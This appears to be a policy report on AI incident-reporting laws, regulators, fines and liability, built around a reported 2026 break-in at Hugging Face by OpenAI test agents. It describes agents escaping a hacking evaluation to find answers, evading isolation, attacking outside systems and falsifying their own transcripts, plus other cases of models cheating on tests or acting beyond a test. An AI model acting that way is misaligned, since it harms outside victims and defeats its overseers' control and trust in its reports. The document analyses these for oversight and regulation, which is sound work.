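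California exempts these reports from public records requests, so the public cannot read them. Under the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, officials may send them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. Officials cannot warn other developers whose models may have the same weakness, and the Institute for Law & AI considers it only arguable that they can tell other states. From 2027, the public will get an anonymised annual summary. In a year with only one or two reports, the summary will have to be very vague to avoid identifying the company.

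The European Commission must also keep incident reports confidential, but Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets it share them with foreign regulators under a confidentiality agreement. American officials could therefore learn about an incident at a Californian company from the Commission.

### How the laws applied to the Hugging Face break-in

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The public learned five days later that OpenAI's agents were responsible. The agents had been taking a test of their hacking skills and escaped from it to look for the answers. About 1,200 agents were involved, about 700 of them in the attack itself. They got around measures meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other, and some falsified the transcripts of their own activity. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* adds that they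 compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure.

Only California's law and the EU AI Act were in force at the time. New York's and Illinois's laws would have led to the same result as California's, since all three use the same definition.

#### The state definition

Nobody died or was injured, and the financial harm was limited, so the incident could qualify only as deception. Arnold and Llerena went through each element of that category.

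The agents may have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI, since they tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But they may simply have used every available means to finish the task, which is not necessarily deception. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, it was not publicly known whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The falsified transcripts that came to light later make the deception element easier to establish.

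The deception must also happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI was evaluating how well its agents could hack assigned targets in a controlled environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, OpenAI had not designed the evaluation to provoke an attack on a real company, so the incident arguably satisfied this element too.

The hardest element to satisfy is that the incident "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Greater hacking ability makes a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements in capability. Arnold and Llerena thought an incident with no injuries and little financial damage fell far short of the mass casualties the statute is meant to address. One could argue the opposite, because the incident involved both an autonomous cyberattack and escape from the developer's control, which are on the statute's list of dangerous conduct. A developer could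 defend either answer in good faith, and it has an obvious incentive to prefer the one that doesn't require a report.

The definition also covers only frontier models. The Institute for Law & AI notes that public data are not enough to confirm whether the unreleased model mainly responsible for the break-in was trained with enough computing power to count as one.

California officials concluded that the incident did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). This is a reasonable reading of the law's wording, but a strange outcome for a law meant to produce evidence about AI risks.

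The state then had to get the details by other means. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI around the start of October (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). In mid-November he sued the company, alleging that its poor security practices made the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). An investigation can uncover far more than an incident report, but this one began about two months after the break-in, and only because the break-in was already public.

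#### The EU definition

OpenAI notified the AI Office, but it is less clear whether it had to. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) rules out most of the harms in the definition of a serious incident. Hugging Face does not count as critical infrastructure under EU law, nobody was hurt, and the public record does not suggest a sufficiently serious breach of fundamental rights. The remaining harm is serious harm to property, which appears to mean physical objects in this context, so on a literal reading OpenAI did not have to report the incident.

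The definition fits frontier models badly because legislators wrote it for AI systems with a particular purpose, such as software that screens job applicants, and did not adapt it when they added the rules on general-purpose models.

The European Commission has tried to fix this with guidelines that interpret "serious incidents" as including serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model. The guidelines give cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's parameters as examples. Bastians and Herbosch argue that the word "self" shows that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. The code of practice also requires signatories to report any serious cybersecurity breach that their model directly or indirectly led to.

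The broad reading in the guidelines is persuasive, partly because EU courts interpret a provision in light of its purpose, which here is to keep the AI Office informed about systemic risks. But the guidelines do not bind courts or companies. OpenAI has signed the code, so it would find the broad reading hard to dispute. Meta, which refused to sign, could dispute it more easily.

The EU duty also depends on which models were involved, because the AI Act applies to models on the EU market. OpenAI said that the main model behind the attack was "not intended for public release". But other agents were built on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, after the incident had begun but before the agents compromised Hugging Face. Their involvement probably brought the incident within the Act. Bastians and Herbosch argue that once a marketed model is involved, the report has to cover every model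 that played a significant role. If the same attack had involved only unreleased models, OpenAI would have had a stronger case for not reporting it.

The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. The EU regime worked better than California's in this case because a regulator received a report and could ask for more. OpenAI deserves some of the credit, though, because it reported an incident that it could have argued the law didn't cover.

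### Incidents that came to light late

Developers have been less forthcoming about other incidents. In May 2026 OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a site where programmers share Ruby code, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' login details. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office. In June its agents breached an Australian government health portal that holds Medicare statistics, and OpenAI has not said whether it reported that breach. Bastians and Herbosch suspect that the legal uncertainty is at least partly to blame.

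After discovering the Australian breach, OpenAI waited a month to tell the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of finishing its investigation first. Fischer and Presta report that Google waited nearly two months to publicly disclose an incident in which its Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside lab was testing it, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

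These delays happened after someone had noticed the problem, but a model can also misbehave for months before anyone notices. In July, a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic discovered this in late September and told the police in early October (Hoefer, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, 2026). The police criticised the delay, but most of it came before the discovery, so a 72-hour deadline could have shortened it by only a few days. The state and EU deadlines all start when the developer learns of an incident, or reasonably should recognise one from what it knows, and none of them penalises a developer for monitoring its agents poorly.

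The GDPR's deadline also starts only when a controller becomes aware of a breach, but controllers cannot delay it by failing to investigate. The GDPR separately requires adequate security. The Institute for Law & AI proposes a comparable duty for AI, which would require reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

### Why waiting for harm prevents learning

Privacy regulators lose little information when organizations only have to report breaches that pass a harm test. American states that apply such a test still receive plenty of reports, because many breaches pass it, and the breaches that fail it mostly resemble those that pass. For example, a regulator can learn how criminals trick hotel staff into revealing passwords from the breaches that are reported.

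A frontier AI regulator that requires reports only of deaths may receive no reports until a disaster happens. Suppose that agents across the industry escape their test environments 50 times a year, and that one escape in 1,000 kills someone (both figures are invented). A law that required companies to report deaths would produce one report every 20 years on average, while a law that required them to report escapes would produce about 50 a year. That number would usually vary by only about seven (the square root of 50) through chance alone. If better safeguards cut escapes to 25 a year, a regulator that counted escapes would probably notice within a year, but one that counted only deaths would most likely see zero before and after.

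Regulators would have to interpret a count of escapes carefully, because it could also rise if developers got better at detecting them, and regulators would learn little from it about the risk from biological weapons. But even a single report can be useful if it is detailed enough. Arnold and Llerena list questions about the Hugging Face break-in that were unanswered at first, such as how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, how OpenAI detected the attack, and whether similar incidents had happened before.

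The RubyGems incident happened two months before the Hugging Face break-in, and the breach in Australia happened one month before. If OpenAI had noticed by then what its agents were doing, a report on either incident might have led a regulator to ask how the company isolated them. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) says that after the Hugging Face break-in became known, other developers quickly identified similar incidents of their own, including some they had not previously detected. This is good evidence that disclosing one company's failure helps others find their own.

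Another problem with the fourth state category is that it often takes an investigation to find out whether a model was deceptive or an incident increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena argue that a reporting law should produce that information, not require the developer to have it before reporting.

### Changing the trigger

People who disagree about much else support reform. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September Governor Newsom ordered officials to propose a new definition of critical safety incidents that would include "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026). The resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, would expand incident reporting and let the state order an immediate shutdown in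 an emergency (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The legislature would have to pass any change to SB 53.

The Institute for Law & AI offers the most specific replacement. It would make four kinds of event reportable whether or not they cause harm:

- someone accesses, changes or copies unreleased model weights without permission;
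- a model gets around its developer's controls;
- a model carries out an autonomous cyberattack;
- critical infrastructure suffers damage or disruption.

Developers would also report any death, serious injury or substantial property damage that a model materially contributed to through one of the law's catastrophic risks or through automated AI research. This list would clearly cover the Hugging Face break-in. Its main advantage is that developers can usually tell whether a listed event happened without first deciding how dangerous it was.

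The federal government has taken a similar approach in voluntary guidance. In October 2026 three agencies, including the standards institute NIST and the National Security Agency, published practices for handling incidents that occur while developers train and evaluate advanced agents. According to Hoefer, the guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and undermines the operator's safeguards that keep it on task or under human oversight. An event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. If a hacker tricks the agent into misbehaving, the guidance does not treat the event as primarily a control incident, because the cause is different.

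A list can easily miss some events that fit this definition well. In May and August 2026, Anthropic was testing a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice version failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. Anthropic reported the episode to the government, although the model had not hacked or stolen anything or hurt anyone. Hoefer thinks it looks much like a control incident, because the model went from a test into a live government process without being instructed to.

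Both proposals also cover near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines these as events that could have resulted in real-world harm but did not. The federal guidance defines a control near miss more narrowly, as an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. The narrower definition is probably more practical for a mandatory law, because almost any error by a capable model could have caused harm in some circumstances. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tests. If every such attempt were reportable, a regulator could receive thousands of reports about cheating and overlook a report that an agent nearly reached the internet.

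The Institute for Law & AI would add a catch-all for near misses and other events that the developer considers material to public safety, public health or national security. This would cover events that the objective list did not anticipate. But a developer that prefers not to report could decide that nothing was material, so the catch-all is useful only alongside the list.

The FRONTIER Act, which is pending in Congress, would also require developers to report some incidents that have not yet caused harm. It would have an advantage over state reforms because one federal agency would receive incident reports from every developer.

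### Which models the duty should cover

A better trigger would still miss incidents if it applied only to released models or only to the largest ones. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from an AI governance think tank, recommends covering incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. California's definition does not exclude internal use, and reports there must state whether the incident involved internal use. The gap is wider in Europe, where the Act may not cover an incident that involves only unreleased models.

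Bastians and Herbosch suggest extending the EU duty to internal models whose actions have a substantial effect within the EU, though they are unsure whether the current Act supports this. The extension might not cover the Australian breach if it had no effect in the EU, but the AI Office would presumably want to know that a company's agents had broken into a government system, even outside the EU.

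The Institute for Law & AI would also have frontier developers report on all their foundation models, regardless of the computing power used to train them. Attaching the duty to the developer would keep the law useful even as the computing threshold becomes outdated. The Office of Emergency Services could add reportable categories by regulation.

None of this would help with dangerous agents that no frontier developer controls. Matias and Zhang point to June 2026 research from the University of Toronto showing that AI models anyone can run on a local computer could power a worm, a program that spreads from one device to another. The worm adapted its strategy as it spread. If criminals released a similar worm, frontier developers might not know about it, let alone have a duty to report it. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting that does not depend on the large companies. California's portal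 for the public is a start, but someone who finds a worm on an office network is more likely to call a cybersecurity firm.

### Keeping evidence and investigating

An early report is necessarily incomplete, so its value depends on the later investigation. LaRoche (2026) argues in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the state laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation should follow or what evidence a developer must keep. If a company deletes an agent's logs under its normal schedule before anyone asks for them, investigators may never learn why the agent acted as it did.

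The Hugging Face case also shows that keeping logs may not be enough. Some of the agents falsified their transcripts, which would have misled an investigator who relied on them. The federal guidance calls for tamper-resistant logs and for reconstructing what the agents did. In practice, a developer would need to record activity somewhere the agents cannot write to, such as a separate server that logs every network connection.

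GovAI wants the law to specify which data developers must preserve. It also wants more reliable ways of attributing an agent's actions to whoever runs it. When an unknown agent attacks a company, the victim may not know whom to contact, and if the developer hasn't noticed the attack, nobody can stop the agent at its source.

The Institute for Law & AI proposes that developers keep evidence for five years, the same period as in the EU's code. Its proposal would also let California's Office of Emergency Services compel records and testimony, direct a developer to investigate particular questions, bring in outside experts to examine the systems, and publish its findings. These powers would be especially useful when a company's first account is vague. The state's attorney general can already compel evidence, but a safety investigator would use it to find out what would have prevented the incident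 rather than to establish who broke the law.

Transport investigators deliberately keep their work separate from decisions about legal liability. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aviation accident, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. The board's recommendations go to the whole industry. GovAI similarly recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious AI incidents and near misses, with plans to fix the failures, checks that developers carry out those plans, and lessons shared across the industry.

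The outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in was useful, but it was limited because it was voluntary. The investigators had to leave OpenAI's offices after six days and keep to questions agreed with the company, which an investigator with legal powers would not have had to do. GovAI says that voluntary investigations of recent incidents identified concrete lessons, but that their limited scope left important questions unanswered.

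Sharing lessons may be easier to introduce than a new investigative agency. The Institute for Law & AI proposes letting California send confidential alerts to developers exposed to the same vulnerability and publish anonymised findings as soon as they are useful. Legislators could allow this by removing a few restrictions from existing laws, since the state would only be passing on information it already has.

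### The case against broader reporting

#### Burden

Companies must spend time on each report, often while they are still trying to stop the incident, and someone in government has to read it. Deciding which incidents must be reported can also take years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, there was still no settled definition of which incidents were reportable. A long dispute over what counts as a near miss in AI could delay reports that everyone agrees are necessary.

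The number of reports should be manageable, at least for now. The Governor of California's office refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments, while the British privacy regulator received about 14,000 breach reports in one year. A small team of specialists could read dozens of reports properly, but hiring them is harder. Singer and colleagues say that California must decide early how to triage incident information, because later practice will build on that decision.

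Arnold and Llerena suggest ways to make reporting less burdensome. A developer could send a simple notice while it deals with the incident and provide the details afterwards. It could report less urgent events periodically, much as American hospitals report small data breaches once a year. AI models change too quickly for annual reports, but quarterly reports of near misses would fit the schedule on which California already receives summaries of internal risks. Only events that police or other companies might still stop need a deadline measured in hours.

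#### Confidentiality

A detailed report may describe an unpatched weakness, a trade secret or a method for making a model dangerous. A leak becomes more likely if many agencies hold copies. This is a good reason to restrict who can read the technical parts, but less of a reason to keep the existence of an incident secret. The public discussion of the Hugging Face break-in showed that outsiders can ask useful questions without the technical details.

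Too much secrecy also makes the information less useful, as with the limits on sharing internal-use assessments that Arnold and Llerena criticised. A state emergency agency that learned of a dangerous unreleased model could do little about it on its own.

#### Reasons not to look

The most serious objection is that mandatory reporting could lead developers to look less carefully for problems. A company that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents, file more reports and look worse than a competitor that monitors poorly. A candid report can also become evidence against the company. Hoefer points out that an account of what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident.

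OpenAI's experience may have strengthened this incentive. It disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in, notified the AI Office and let outsiders investigate, and it now faces an investigation in Brussels and a lawsuit in California. Another developer could conclude that OpenAI should have said less. Silence would also have been risky for OpenAI, however, because Hugging Face had already discovered the attack and gone public. Developers would be much more tempted to stay silent about an incident that no outsider had noticed.

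GovAI proposes trialling safe harbours, which protect a company from some of the consequences of reporting early and candidly. Aviation has a safe harbour for individuals. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a safety rule and reports it within ten days to a system run by NASA, the aviation regulator will generally not impose a penalty, even if it learns of the violation from another source. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, removes identifying details before it shares the reports.

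An AI version of aviation incident reporting would need some changes. With so few frontier developers, removing a company's name from a report would not hide its identity from anyone who follows the industry. Broad immunity would also be much more valuable to a company than to a pilot. A developer could run a reckless test, report the damage promptly and escape responsibility, leaving the victims to bear the harm.

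A narrower safe harbour would protect only the report, so the company's conduct could still be challenged. Regulators could agree not to use a prompt report as evidence against the company, as courts do with transport safety investigations, while victims could still sue using other evidence. Under the EU's code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which is a small step in this direction. Bastians and Herbosch suggest that the AI Office go further by announcing that it will treat providers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and will focus on monitoring rather than sanctioning them.

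A safe harbour for reporting incidents works best if staying silent is risky. The Institute for Law & AI's proposed duty to detect incidents would make silence riskier, because a developer could no longer defend itself by saying it had not looked. So would whistleblowers and victims, who might reveal an incident themselves. A developer that expects this has a good reason to report first, especially if the safe harbour only protects developers that report early.

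## Regulators, fines and remedies

The risk a developer takes by staying silent depends on who enforces the reporting duty and how much they can fine a company for breaking it. European privacy law allows very large fines, but the authorities that impose them have often been slow. The American AI laws allow much smaller fines.

### Europe's data protection authorities

A data protection authority can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for violating the GDPR's basic principles or people's rights. The ceiling is half that for breaking the rules on most of the governance tools, such as impact assessments, breach notification and the data protection officer.

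When a company operates in several EU countries, the authority in the country where it has its main European base leads the investigation. The others can object to its draft decision, and the European Data Protection Board settles any dispute by a binding vote. This spares companies 27 separate investigations. But many of the largest American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish authority received most of the biggest cases.

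On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply, the campaign group noyb complained that Facebook and Instagram forced users to accept personalised advertising. The Irish authority eventually proposed fining Facebook €28 million to €36 million. Other authorities objected, and the board overruled Ireland on the main legal question. The final fines, issued in January 2023, more than four and a half years after the complaints, were €210 million for Facebook and €180 million for Instagram.

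GDPR fines totalled about €1.2 billion in 2025 and €7.1 billion since 2018, according to DLA Piper's January 2026 survey. Ireland imposed more than half of the total, including the largest fine, €1.2 billion against Meta in 2023. By early 2026, Ireland had collected less than 1% of the fines it had imposed, mainly because companies can delay payment by appealing. Fines are also rare. noyb calculated from official statistics that only about 1.3% of the cases authorities handled from 2018 to 2023 ended in a fine.

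The authorities blame a lack of resources for much of this. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency interviewed staff at all 27 national authorities for a 2024 report and found that most had too few people and too little money. A new EU regulation is meant to speed up cross-border cases by setting a 15-month deadline for most investigations, with an extension for complex ones, but it applies only from April 2027.

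The AI Act avoids the lead-authority problem for the most capable models because the AI Office supervises all their providers itself. The office can propose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But it is part of the European Commission, which also negotiates trade with the United States, so it is less independent than a data protection authority.

### American enforcers

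The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act. It has to obtain an order against the company, and can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation of that order. Facebook's $5 billion penalty in 2019 was for violating such an order. The penalty equalled about 9% of Facebook's revenue for the previous year, more than twice what the GDPR would allow. Yet the company's share price rose when newspapers reported the figure, probably because investors had feared something worse.

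State attorneys general enforce state privacy and consumer protection laws. Texas settled with Meta for $1.4 billion in 2024 over facial recognition, and with Google for nearly as much in 2025 over location tracking and other practices. Settlements can be this large because many of these laws set a penalty for each violation, and a company that mistreats millions of users may have committed millions of violations.

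Attorneys general also enforce the three frontier AI laws. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. In Illinois, as Levi and colleagues explain, it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the Attorney General can sue. New York has the same limits as Illinois, although the version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have allowed $10 million and $30 million. These penalties are also per violation, but a developer that fails to publish its framework commits one violation, or perhaps a few, however many people the failure endangers.

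### A broken safety promise as deception

Attorneys general and the FTC can also use consumer protection law against AI developers. Under the FTC's policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who interpret it reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The agency has applied this test to privacy policies since the late 1990s. In 2020, for example, it accused Zoom of advertising end-to-end encryption while keeping keys that could unlock customers' meetings.

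The FTC has applied the same test to claims about physical safety. In 2024 it accused Evolv, which sells AI-powered security scanners to schools, of exaggerating how well they detected weapons. One scanner had missed a knife that a student then used to stab a classmate. Evolv settled and had to let some schools cancel their contracts.

Suppose a developer promises not to use a new model internally until outside experts have tested it, and then uses the model without waiting. The promise is misleading, and a customer could reasonably have believed it. The developer might argue that customers choose a chatbot for its price and quality and never read safety frameworks. That defence would probably be weak, because hardly anyone reads privacy policies either, and the FTC presumes that express claims are material.

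Deception law is less suited to protecting bystanders, who never relied on the developer's promises. The FTC's power over unfair practices protects them better because it covers practices that cause or are likely to cause substantial injury, if people cannot reasonably avoid the injury and the benefits do not outweigh it.

The word "likely" could be an obstacle when the harm is a rare catastrophe. In a 2016 case against the medical laboratory LabMD, the FTC argued that a small chance of a large enough injury could qualify. A federal appeals court doubted this when it suspended the agency's order. In 2018 the court threw out the order on other grounds, finding its requirement for a "reasonable" security programme too vague to enforce. An order against an AI developer would therefore need to specify what the company must do, which is hard when experts disagree about which safeguards work.

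### The FTC's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

The FTC may soon have to decide how far these powers reach. According to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026), it opened an investigation into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies in summer 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September. Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, called the investigation the first major US regulatory action since reports of rogue AI incidents.

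On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, asking for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC wants to compare what the companies promised with what they did. On 26 October, the same day Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives. Anthropic warned that the investigation could lead to significant costs and to changes in its models' design (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

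If the FTC finds violations, the usual outcome would be a consent order. It could turn a developer's voluntary safety policy into a binding duty for 20 years, with outside assessments like those in the Facebook order. But no such order exists, so its terms are conjecture. An order might also be cancelled early. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled a year-old order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool, saying the order burdened AI innovation.

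The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, is also suspicious of AI companies that ask for regulation. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reports that he said they were trying to frighten Americans into supporting a regulatory "moat" against smaller competitors. So he may prefer punishing specific false statements to writing detailed safety rules for the industry.

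State attorneys general and a public interest law group have moved faster. On 28 September, Florida's attorney general asked a court for a temporary injunction against OpenAI, alleging that its safety measures were inadequate. Walker also reported that a public interest law group sued OpenAI the next day over the Hugging Face break-in, calling its conduct an "unfair business practice". In October, a group of state attorneys general sued, alleging that the company had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. California's suit over the break-in followed in November. General consumer protection law has so far produced more enforcement against frontier developers than the statutes written for them.

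### The White House accord

The day before the FTC confirmed its investigation, President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reported that each company agreed to adopt strong internal controls, have an independent external auditor check whether the controls work, and set up a board committee to review the auditors' reports.

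The 2019 Facebook order had much the same elements as the accord: a programme, an outside assessor and a board committee. But Facebook faced penalties for breaking its order, while the accord is not legally enforceable, as Hürriyet Daily News noted in *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said a committee of about ten people would watch over it. According to the accord's text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

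Supporters can point out that companies sometimes act on safety concerns without a legal order. OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before the signing, after the model did poorly in safety tests. But NPR reported that companies were already taking some of the steps in some form, or had promised to. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of putting so much faith in self-policing when companies had just disclosed hacking incidents.

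Privacy law offers one way to make such a pledge enforceable. From 2000 to 2015, American companies could join Safe Harbor, a voluntary programme whose members promised to follow European privacy principles. The FTC brought deception cases against dozens of companies that falsely claimed to be members or to follow the rules. The agency could try the same against a company that signed the accord and told the public that an independent auditor had checked its controls, but had never hired one. The agency would find it much harder to prove that the controls were not "robust".

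### Federal efforts to override state laws

The administration prefers self-regulation partly because it wants to avoid a patchwork of state rules. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The department formed the task force on 9 January 2026, according to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*. The Commerce Department was also supposed to identify "onerous" state AI laws by 11 March, as Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported.

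In April the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado AI law, the only state law that the executive order had singled out. Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on a request for an injunction, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The company therefore got temporary relief from the law before any judge had decided whether it was valid.

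A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* explains that state laws remain in effect until a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them. Congress has several drafts to consider. A House draft from June 2026 could override several state laws, including three on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which came out of the same effort, would bar states from imposing new substantive duties on developers concerning catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

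Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating another bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the bill would override state AI laws and create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. No text was public in September, and the negotiators may have to start again when Democrats take control of Congress in January.

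Deception law would probably survive most of these proposals. The White House's framework would stop states from regulating AI development but let them enforce general fraud and consumer protection laws, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The FRONTIER Act would also preserve states' authority over consumer protection, according to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker. But deception law only punishes false statements, so if Congress removed state requirements that developers publish frameworks without creating a federal requirement, a developer could avoid liability by promising nothing. The FRONTIER Act would avoid this by requiring frameworks nationally.

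### What a fine would cost a developer

A fine deters a company if the amount, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds what the company gains from breaking the law. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter. That is about $128,000 a minute, so the company would need about 23 minutes of revenue to cover Illinois's maximum fine for a repeat violation.

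| Law | Maximum penalty | Cost to a company with $68 billion in annual revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR | 4% of turnover; 2% for most governance duties | $2.7 billion; $1.4 billion |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of turnover | $2 billion |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes of revenue |
| New York and Illinois | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 8 minutes, then 23 minutes |
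| FRONTIER Act (proposed), emergency orders | $10 million per violation per day | About 5% of each day's revenue |

Suppose a safety test would delay a new model by a week, and the delay would cost the company a tenth of that week's revenue, or about $130 million. A $3 million fine would not deter the company from skipping the test, even if it were certain to be caught. A fine of 3% of annual turnover would deter it if the chance of paying were above about 6%, and a fine of 4% would deter it if the chance were above about 5%.

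For a company growing this fast, though, the European ceiling is lower than current revenue would suggest, because the AI Act bases it on turnover in the previous financial year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. At that rate, annual revenue would be $5.6 billion, and the 3% ceiling would be $168 million. A fine of that size would outweigh the $130 million only if the company expected a more than 77% chance of paying it.

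The fines look even smaller compared with the harm. The state laws' damage threshold is $1 billion, over 300 times Illinois's maximum fine. A regulator that caught one violation in four would have to fine each offender it caught $4 billion to make companies take $1 billion in damage fully into account. Neither European ceiling is that high, even for a company with $68 billion in revenue.

Because most violations do not cause a disaster, the state laws' maximum fine of $3 million could be adequate for harms near the threshold. If a late report raised the chance of $1 billion in damage by one in 1,000, the expected harm would be $1 million, and the fine would be adequate if regulators caught at least a third of offenders. But if the late report raised the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by the same amount, the expected harm would be $1 billion, far more than the maximum fine.

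Besides leading to a fine, a violation could worry investors and help private plaintiffs, and a court might order the company to change its practices. These other consequences probably matter more to a large developer than the fine, but they are hard to predict.

### Harm larger than the company can pay for

Higher fines would help only up to the amount an offender can pay. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that people who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to prevent it, because they ignore the part beyond their means.

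The invented catastrophe from the risk matrix has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $1 trillion in damage, so the expected harm is $100 million. A company worth $500 billion can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is only $50 million. If a safeguard that removed the risk cost $70 million, society would gain from it but the company would not. Raising the fine to $1 trillion would change nothing, because the company could not pay it. A start-up worth $5 billion would have an expected loss of only $500,000 and even less reason to buy the safeguard.

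#### Liability before the disaster

One solution is to make companies pay for the risks they take, before a catastrophe happens. Fines for breaking safety rules do this crudely. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by law professor Gabriel Weil, makes a more ambitious proposal that courts could add punitive damages when an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. The damages would reflect the larger risk.

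Suppose that recklessly releasing a model creates $100 million in expected catastrophic harm and has a one in five chance of first causing a smaller accident for which the victims can sue. If courts awarded $500 million in punitive damages after each such accident, the release would cost the developer an expected $100 million, equal to the expected catastrophic harm.

Weil's approach would be hard to apply because a jury would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, so a victim of a small accident who received $1 million in compensation could seldom obtain $500 million in punitive damages. The approach also cannot help if there is no small accident first, which may well be the case for biological weapons.

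#### Insurance

A legislature could require developers to buy insurance for harm beyond what they could pay for on their own. Insurers would then have a reason to check developers' safeguards and charge careless companies more. American nuclear power plants are insured partly this way. Each site must carry $500 million in insurance, and if an accident costs more than that, all the operators contribute to a shared fund. Together, the insurance and the fund provide over $16 billion, and the law caps the industry's liability at that amount.

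Insurance improves safety only if the insurer can tell careful companies from careless ones. Insurers normally judge this from past claims, but there are none for AI catastrophes. An insurer that charged everyone the same would weaken the incentive to be careful. Few insurers could cover $1 trillion in damage anyway, so the government would still bear the worst losses, as it would after a very large nuclear accident.

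#### Licensing and certification

A licence works differently because the regulator checks the safeguards before the company takes the risk, whatever the company could pay afterwards. Licensing, or a power to block a dangerous model, is so the most direct answer to Shavell's problem. A fine alone would not be enough to enforce the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, since a company that earns $186 million a day might consider $10 million a day affordable. The bill therefore makes wilful violations a crime.

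Ball (2025) suggests a voluntary alternative in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. The government would authorise several competing private bodies to certify that developers meet a heightened standard of care. Developers that opted in would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models.

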